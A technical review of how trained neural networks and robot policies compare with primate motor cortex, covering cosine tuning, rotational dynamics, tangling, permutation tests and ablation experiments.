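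In the monkeys, neurons tended to prefer the same reaching directions as the muscle groups the researchers had associated them with. The combined activity of each group of neurons also predicted when and for which movements its muscles would be active. The researchersused one task to classify the neurons and another to test them. This makes the result much more convincing than a correlation within a single task, where any two quantities that vary with direction tend to be related.

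The association with muscles is statistical, so it does not establish that a neuron connects to those muscles. A neuron related to the direction of force at the hand might also behave consistently across the two tasks, although this makes it harder to explain why the neurons predict muscle activity over time. One subgroup of neurons reversed its directional preference between the tasks, which the researchers suggest could reflect a role in controlling opposing muscles. A neuron that always had the same effect on the same muscles would probably not reverse its preference.

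### A layer of twelve units

Teka and colleagues point out that Lillicrap and Scott's model had no spinal circuits. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* (Verduzco-Flores and De Schutter, 2022) describes a model that includes a simple spinal cord. The model has only 74 units, 12 of which represent the motor cortex, and it moves an arm with six muscles. The 12 cortical units receive the difference between each muscle's current length and the length it should have at the target. The spinal units convert the cortical activity into muscle commands that reduce these differences.

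The researchers tested three main versions of the model. One learned the connections from the cortex to the spinal cord, another the connections that bring errors into the cortex, and the third had fixed connections set by hand. They ran each version 20 times and tested it on eight targets. On average, 11.8 of the 12 units were tuned to direction in the first version, and all 12 were tuned in the other two (p < 0.001 for each tuned unit).

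The version with fixed connections is an unusual control because the researchers chose its weights to make the arm reach its targets, instead of training them or setting them at random. Its units were still tuned to direction, so a working feedback controller can have this tuning regardless of how its connections were set.

Verduzco-Flores and De Schutter also predicted the units' preferred directions. In the simplest case, a unit receives the error of one muscle and prefers the target for which that muscle has to shorten most. If it receives a mixture of errors, its preferred direction should be the corresponding mixture of the muscles' directions. These predictions explained between 74% and 88% of the variance in preferred angle, depending on the version.

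The predictions used the weights of the signals entering the cortical units, not the weights of the units' connections to muscles. In this kind of controller the two sets of weights should be related, because a muscle's error has to activate muscles that reduce it. So even if the input weights give good predictions, the output weights might give equally good ones.

The preferred directions also clustered along one axis. After aligning the workspaces, Verduzco-Flores and De Schutter found average axes between 99° and 104° in the model, compared with 117° in monkeys. They describe the clustering as "almost trivially true" for their model, since the directions come from only six muscles. Each unit also has a partner that receives the same signals with the opposite sign, so the design favours opposite preferred directions. The similar angle is better evidence of a resemblance to M1 than the two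 clusters are, although a model with so few units can match M1 only roughly.

The model's movements are also unlike those of a healthy monkey, so a network can have realistic directional tuning without producing realistic movements. Each reach lasted five seconds, and the hand was about 3 centimetres from the target on average, although the targets were only 10 centimetres from the start. The researchers compare the slow, curved paths to those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, which the model leaves out.

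### Pretraining a network before comparing it with cortex

A monkey in a centre-out experiment has reached for things all its life, whereas most networks start with random weights and learn only the experiment's task. Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, tested whether this difference matters. They first trained a recurrent network of 100 units to reach with MotorNet's arm between many pairs of points across the workspace. The pretrained network could perform the centre-out task without further training.

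Some of the network's units behaved like familiar kinds of M1 neurons. One was tuned only during preparation, another responded strongly only during movement, and a third reversed its preferred direction after the go signal. Bu and colleagues used these units as illustrations, but their main comparison was between the activity of whole populations in the network and in two monkeys.

They compared the networks' units with the monkeys' neurons in two ways. Canonical correlation analysis finds the combinations of units and of neurons whose activity matches best. Dynamical similarity analysis compares how activity changes from one moment to the next and gives a distance that is lower for more similar systems. By both measures, the pretrained networks were closer to the monkeys' neural activity than networks trained only on centre-out tasks. The average distance was 0.045 for the pretrained networks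 and 0.076 for the others. Pretraining on more points brought the networks closer still.

In the canonical correlation analysis, all the networks matched the monkeys' activity well in the first three dimensions and differed clearly only from the fourth onward. A population of perfectly cosine-tuned units with fixed preferred directions varies with direction along only two dimensions. Basic directional tuning may therefore lie mostly within the activity that all the networks reproduced. If so, counting tuned units would not show the benefit of pretraining.

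Bu and colleagues estimated their confidence intervals by resampling recording sessions, which does not measure how much the result would vary between networks with different initial weights. Yet they cite evidence that networks trained on the same task can reach qualitatively different solutions, only some of which resemble neural data.

Pretraining also helped when targets appeared one after another at random positions, although the monkey data for that task came from a single session. Pretraining worsened the match to the monkey data when two targets appeared at once and had to be reached in sequence. Networks trained from scratch on this double reach had distances of 0.049 and 0.025 from the monkey data, while the pretrained ones ranged from 0.067 to 0.100. Bu and colleagues infer that the motor cortex plans the two movements as a unit, so a network pretrained on single reaches lacks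 the right dynamics.

However, they had frozen the recurrent weights of the pretrained networks and adjusted only the smaller network that processes the task instructions. Networks trained from scratch could change all their weights to suit the double reach. The pretrained networks did better with successive targets even with frozen weights, but planning two movements in advance may place greater demands on the recurrent connections. Repeating the comparison with those weights free to change would show whether experience of single reaches is a disadvantage or the pretrained networks had too little freedom to learn the double reach.

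## What tuned units reveal about how a network computes

A researcher who reports many cosine-tuned units in a layer could be making any of four claims. The weakest is that the units' activity correlates with movement direction. The others are that a decoder can read direction from the whole layer, that the network uses these units to produce its output, and that the network computes movements as M1 does.

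| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A unit's activity correlates with direction | A fit with enough directions, an estimate of noise and an untrained network for comparison |
| A decoder can read direction from the layer | Accurate decoding of held-out movements |
| The network uses the unit | Errors that appear when researchers change the unit's activity, but not when they make an equally large change elsewhere |
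| The network computes as M1 does | Agreement with M1 on properties that rival models lack |

A unit can correlate perfectly with direction and have no effect on the output, for instance if all its outgoing weights are zero. A layer can also encode direction even if none of its units looks tuned. Suppose 200 units have equal modulation depths, evenly spread preferred directions and an R² of only 0.05 each, and the rest of their variance is independent across units. None would meet a tuning threshold of 0.2, but a sum that weights them like one component of a population vector would have an R² of 0.84.

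Information can also be easy to read from a network that hardly uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five robot policies, networks that convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. A simple linear decoder identified the category of instruction from each policy's late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, one policy, π0.5, did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The instruction mattered much more when the same scene allowed several tasks. In one such set of tasks, deleting the instruction reduced π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. Whether a network uses information can therefore depend on the task, and the result of a causal test on one task may not hold for another.

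### A network whose preferred directions change

The recurrent network that Michaels and colleagues trained on 13 reaches is a useful case because its tuning looks convincing at first. It has 200 units, which receive the sine and cosine of the target's angle and a signal that holds back the movement until the go signal. Each unit keeps a running total x, which changes according to:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢₖ rₖ + Σ Bᵢₖ uₖ

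Here r is the activity of the network's units, u is the input, J and B are the trained weights, and τ is a time constant of 50 milliseconds. A unit is silent when its total is negative. Otherwise, its activity rises with the total until it levels off. Two weighted sums of the activity give the horizontal and vertical velocity of the hand. The equation contains no preferred directions, and the network receives no feedback from the hand.

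A velocity-tuning model fitted the units with a mean adjusted R² of 0.63, similar to results from M1. The population vector pointed close to the true direction for all 13 reaches, and adding up successive vectors reproduced most of each hand path. These results are strong evidence for the first two claims, correlation and decoding.

The individual units were much less stable. Their preferred directions changed little late in the waiting period, then changed rapidly after the go signal. Michaels and colleagues correlated each unit's responses to the 13 directions at the start of the movement with its responses to them later. The correlation fell as the movement went on, as it did in recordings from a monkey's premotor cortex and M1. The correlations did not form two separate groups, so the network was not a mixture of units that kept their tuning and units that reversed it.

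All this is compatible with an accurate population vector, because Sanger showed that such a vector requires only weak conditions on the population. It does not require each unit to have a lasting preferred direction.

### Rotational dynamics

The alternative to describing units one by one is to treat the activity of the whole population as a single point in a space with one axis per unit. During a reach, the point moves along a path. Researchers first reduce the space to a few dimensions that capture most of the variance, then fit a rule for how the point moves:

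dx/dt = M x

Here x is the position of the point and M is a matrix. If M is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry, the point moves at right angles to the line joining it to the origin. Its distance from the origin therefore stays constant, and the motion is a pure rotation. The method jPCA finds the skew-symmetric matrix that best fits the data. Comparing that matrix's R² with the R² of an unrestricted M measures how much of the predictable motion is rotation.

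In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported strong rotations in the population activity of monkey premotor cortex and M1. They proposed that preparation sets the population's starting point, the movement unfolds from there, and the rotations supply oscillations that the muscles combine. Two oscillations of fixed frequency, with a different size and timing for each reach, fit muscle activity with correlations of at least 0.97.

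Rotation does not exclude cosine tuning. Suppose that the starting point depends linearly on the target, so that x(0) = a cos θ + b sin θ, where a and b are fixed vectors. The rule above then gives:

x(t) = (e^(Mt) a) cos θ + (e^(Mt) b) sin θ

Every unit's activity is a perfect cosine function of direction, θ, at every moment, but the coefficients change over time, and the preferred direction usually changes with them. In the simplest case, with two units, the first has activity cos(θ + ωt), where ω is the speed of rotation. Michaels and colleagues used 2.8 cycles per second as one of the frequencies in a simulation. At that frequency, the unit's preferred direction would turn through about 300° during a 300-millisecond reach. Averaging its activity over the reach would reduce the modulation depth to 18% of its true value, but a cosine would still fit the averages perfectly.

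Every unit in a network could therefore count as tuned even if none has a fixed preferred direction. The two accounts differ on whether a preferred direction is a lasting property of a unit and on what drives the activity from moment to moment.

### Testing where the rotations come from

Finding rotations is not conclusive either, because the activity of a population of ordinary cosine-tuned neurons can appear to rotate. Michaels and colleagues simulated 200 neurons with fixed preferred directions. Each neuron fired a bell-shaped burst during the movement, and the timing of the bursts varied between neurons with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, close to the variation reported for M1. The resulting rotations were about as strong as those in the monkey, whereas Churchland and colleagues had found only weak rotations in a similar simulation without the differences in timing.

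Two neurons can produce this pattern without influencing each other. If one fires its burst slightly after the other, its activity rises and falls later, so plotting one neuron's activity against the other's traces a loop.

Michaels and colleagues designed the covariance-matched permutation test to distinguish such loops from those of a dynamical system. It has four steps:

1. For each neuron separately, randomly reassign its responses to different reach directions, keeping each response's time course intact.
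2. Swap pairs of responses within randomly chosen neurons, keeping a swap only if it brings the covariances between neurons closer to their original values.
3. Stop when the covariances are more than 95% similar to the originals, and measure the rotation again.
4. Repeat the procedure up to 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets that rotate more strongly than the original.

Shuffling the directions separately for each neuron preserves each neuron's timing, so rotations that come from delays should remain. In the dynamical model, each reach has its own starting point, shared by the whole population. The shuffling destroys that shared structure, so the rotations should weaken.

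| Population | Share of predictable motion due to rotation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated neurons tuned to velocity, with delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Simulated neurons tuned to velocity, position and acceleration, with delays | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Simulated dynamical model | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Monkey premotor cortex and M1 | 0.77 | < 0.001 |
| Trained network | 0.74 | < 0.001 |

The simulated cosine-tuned neurons rotated slightly more than the monkey's neurons did, so rotation strength would have been misleading. Only the permutation test grouped the trained network with the monkey and the dynamical model.

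This is the best evidence so far that a network computes like M1, but it has limits. The test clearly separates the recordings from the simplest cosine model, in which every neuron has the same burst shape. It separates them less clearly from the richer model, with a p-value of 0.09, not far from the usual cutoff. It can also miss a real dynamical system if the oscillations have the same timing in every reach. Michaels and colleagues therefore recommend it only as an additional control.

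The network's resemblance to the monkey may also come partly from its training, which penalised high activity, large weights and complicated paths through the state space to encourage biologically plausible activity. Training the same network without these penalties would show how much of the resemblance comes from the task.

The test also needs more data than most tuning studies have. When Michaels and colleagues ran it on subsets of the monkey recordings, it generally reached significance only with more than 30 neurons and more than 8 reach directions. The motorSRNN experiment's four directions are far too few, and even the standard centre-out task, with eight targets, has slightly too few.

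### The case for tuning curves

Preferred directions can be useful even if they are not lasting properties of the units. For 200 units and 13 directions, cosine fits compress 2,600 average activities into 600 numbers, and they also predict the responses to directions in between. A model of velocity tuning that accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance over a whole movement is a good summary of the activity, but it should not be mistaken for the mechanism.

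Tuning models also work in practice. Michaels and colleagues call them indispensable to the development of neural prostheses for paralysed patients, although they note that newer algorithms also include population dynamics. A prosthesis needs a reliable relation between neural activity and the intended movement, whatever the reason for that relation. The success of prostheses therefore supports the claim about decoding much more than the claims about use and mechanism.

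Tuning also yields testable predictions. For example, changing a simulated body should shift the clusters of preferred directions, as it did in Lillicrap and Scott's networks. Michaels and colleagues suggest judging both frameworks by how well they generate testable hypotheses, which seems fair.

### Controllers trained with and without cortical data

Recent work has gone beyond checking whether networks come to resemble the motor cortex and has started training them to do so. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, trained two kinds of network to move MotorNet's simulated arm. One was a recurrent network with continuous feedback. The other was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which planned all its muscle commands in advance. The training objective combined reaching error with similarity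 to M1 recordings from one of three monkeys:

loss = reaching error − α × similarity to M1

The similarity is the average correlation between combinations of units and the matching combinations of neurons, and α sets its weight in training. When α is zero, the network learns only from the task.

Kapitonova and Ball mapped the Transformers' activity onto the main dimensions of one monkey's M1 data and coloured each region by reach direction. Different regions corresponded to different directions in M1 and in both the networks trained with M1 data and those trained on the task alone. The maps describe populations rather than the tuning of single units, but they support the same conclusion as the high counts of tuned units in untrained networks. All of these controllers receive the target's coordinates, so one would expect directional organisation with any training.

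Directional organisation also did not explain performance. As a control, Kapitonova and Ball trained networks to match an artificial pattern in which reach directions formed a simple ring. If the M1 data helped mainly by organising direction, the ring should have helped as much. Instead, networks trained with the ring performed worse than those trained with M1 data in all 18 comparisons across monkeys, network types and sets of targets. For the Transformers trained with the third monkey's data, the median squared error on trained targets was 28.2 mm² with the task alone, 20.6 mm² with the ring and 15.9 mm² with M1 data, although all three groups had directionally organised activity.

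The benefit is less clearly specific to brain data. Networks trained to match recorded hand positions and velocities, with no neural data, had the lowest median error in 8 of the 18 comparisons, and networks trained with M1 data had the lowest in the other 10. Kapitonova and Ball had also selected the dimensions of M1 activity that best predicted hand position and velocity. Much of what the networks gained from M1 data may therefore be information about the movement itself. With all monkeys and both network types combined, networks trained with M1 data did significantly better on trained targets and new directions, but not on targets held out from training.

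A better candidate for explaining the difference is tangling, which measures whether similar patterns of activity are about to change in different ways. For each state xᵢ, it is:

Qᵢ = maximum over j of |ẋᵢ − ẋⱼ|² / (|xᵢ − xⱼ|² + c)

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and the constant c prevents division by zero. A high value means that a small disturbance could put the network on the wrong trajectory. Training with M1 data reduced median tangling in the recurrent controllers by 48–68%, and these controllers were also more robust to noisy feedback than those trained on the task alone.

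Across 21 combinations of monkey and training method, lower tangling was associated with lower error (rank correlation 0.69). This is only a correlation, and all the alternative training signals, including random ones, also reduced tangling. But tangling differed between controllers that all had directional organisation. A tuning curve averaged over time could not reveal these differences, because it omits how activity changes from moment to moment.

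### A robot's action code and premotor cortex

A second study shows that direction can easily account for a resemblance to the brain. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) uses Moto, a network that compresses the change between two video frames into eight symbols from a vocabulary of 128. A robot policy can then learn to act by predicting these symbols. Jadhav trained the network to group movements as a monkey's ventral premotor cortex does, using recordings made while the monkey drew shapes.

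To measure the match, Jadhav calculated how different each pair of shapes was in the neural recordings and in the network's symbols, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.52 on five shapes left out of the alignment training. Networks trained on robot video alone scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and those aligned with non-neural targets, such as the pen's motion or descriptions of the shapes, scored below zero. The best of 100 random encoders, which transform the pen's path in arbitrary ways, scored 0.43.

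These numbers don't by themselves show that the network learned something particular to premotor cortex, because the initial direction of the pen stroke, with no network or training, scored 0.65. Jadhav points out that the neural recordings ended 0.2 seconds after each stroke began, while a typical stroke lasted 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, so the recordings mostly reflect how the stroke starts. Four of the five shapes were the same L-shaped stroke in different orientations, which also makes direction an unusually good predictor.

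The comparison is also small, since five shapes give only ten pairs. Even if the pairs were independent and there were no real relation, a rank correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.33. Jadhav averaged over four recording sessions, but all came from one monkey, and each target had only one training run. A control trained on the neural data with the shapes' labels shuffled scored 0.41, and the gap between it and the aligned network could be noise. Tests of whether the aligned code helps a robot were still running.

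Jadhav acknowledges all of this and does not claim that the network captures anything beyond the movement itself. Tuning studies should test whether a network matches the brain better than the simplest available movement variable does, because random encoders may be too easy a comparison.

### Labels and ablations in robot policies

The same problem is larger in robot policies, because they have far more units and researchers label them automatically. Grant and colleagues compared the weights of individual units in π0.5 with the words most associated with them. In the last layer of the part that processes images and language, they linked 40.3% of the 16,384 units to verbs of motion, up from 25.8% in the first layer. They linked another 13.6% to direction.

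These labels are weaker evidence than a tuning curve because they come from associations with words, not from activity during movement. The five categories in the analysis also add up to 97% of the units. If no unit has two labels, nearly every unit received one, so we learn little about a unit from the fact that it has a label.

Grant and colleagues also ran ablations, but not on these units. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. They removed single features associated with a concept and recorded whether the robot still completed its task. Removing a feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy.

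A feature may matter even if ablating it does not cause failure, because other features may carry the same information and compensate for its absence. An ablation that does cause failure can also be misleading. In two of the policies, at least 40% of ablations cut the success rate by half or more in most layers of the part that generates movements. When so many features appear essential, some of the failures probably occur because the network is easy to disrupt.

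One comparison is more favourable to tuning. On one set of tasks, Grant and colleagues removed features from the policy π0.5 that they had chosen for either their association with a concept or their correlation with the robot's actions. Removing the concept features left the success rate at 93%, while removing the action features lowered it by 14 percentage points. At least in π0.5, correlation with movement was the better guide to which features the policy used.

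### Experiments that would connect tuning to computation

In the motorSRNN ablations, researchers removed connections and then counted the tuned units, which tests whether tuning depends on those connections. To find out whether movement depends on the tuned units, researchers need to change those units and measure the movement.

How they do it matters. Suppose the hand's velocity is a weighted sum of the units' activity. A cosine-tuned unit then pushes the hand along a fixed direction, set by its output weights, with a strength of:

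k [b + m cos(θ − θ₀)]

Here k is the size of the output weights. Setting the unit's activity to zero removes its baseline b as well as its tuning. The baseline pushes the hand the same way whatever the target, so losing it can cause a large error that is the same for every direction. Replacing the activity with its average over all directions removes only the cosine. The resulting error should be largest for movements along the unit's preferred direction and its opposite, and zero for movements at right angles.

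The effect of a single unit would usually be too small to notice. In a layer of 200 units with evenly spread preferred directions and equal modulation, where each unit pushes the hand in its preferred direction, one unit contributes at most 1% of the hand's speed. It makes more sense to remove the tuning of a group. In this layer, removing it from every unit that prefers a direction within 45° of rightward would slow a rightward movement by 41% and an upward one by only 9%. A movement aimed diagonally up and to the right would turn about 12° towards vertical.

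This pattern is a much more specific prediction than a general loss of accuracy. Removing the same number of untuned units, matched for how strongly they affect the output, should not produce this pattern. In a recurrent network, the removal will also change the activity of the remaining units, and sensory feedback may correct some of the error. Short interventions would help with both problems, and they are necessary anyway if preferred directions change during the movement.

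Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, similarly tested rotational dynamics. They built a robot arm with artificial muscles, controlled by a recurrent network of 512 units that learned by trial and error. The network's activity developed rotations like those in M1. The rotating part of the activity accounted for less than 15% of the variance. When the researchers converted its strongest component into movement, the arm moved roughly at right angles to the reach. They suggest that the rotations correct the arm's course.

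They then cut the output connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation. This increased reaching error more than cutting connections at random did. A claim that the network uses the rotation requires this kind of evidence, and the result shows that a small part of the variance can matter. But units that drive the rotation may also have unusually strong output connections, so a stricter control would also match connection strength. Because the experiment selected units by their role in the rotation, it does not show what cosine-tuned units do.

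Adding activity is a useful complement to removing it. Grant and colleagues recorded the activity of two layers of π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the robot attempted another. In simulation, the robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. Random activity of the same strength produced movements no closer to the recorded task than chance. On a real arm, inserting the recorded activity made the robot perform the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, compared with 1 of 48 for random activity. An equivalent test of cosine tuning would give the tuned units the activity they normally have for a different target and check whether the hand turns towards it. If the hand turned just as far when untuned units were given their own activity for that target, the tuned units would have no special role.

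Researchers also need to repeat these tests in several networks with different initial weights. Jadhav trained Moto twice on robot video alone, and the two networks assigned almost completely unrelated symbols to the same clips, although both reconstructed the images well. The runs differed in length, which may explain some of the disagreement. Kapitonova and Ball trained 100 networks for each setting, which is practical for small simulated controllers.

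Researchers should report population measures, such as tangling and the permutation test, alongside the count of tuned units in each of these networks. They could then check whether networks with more tuned units reach more accurately, or whether accuracy varies with tangling regardless of the count. They could also check whether removing the tuning of a group of units bends the reaches in the predicted direction in every network or only in some.
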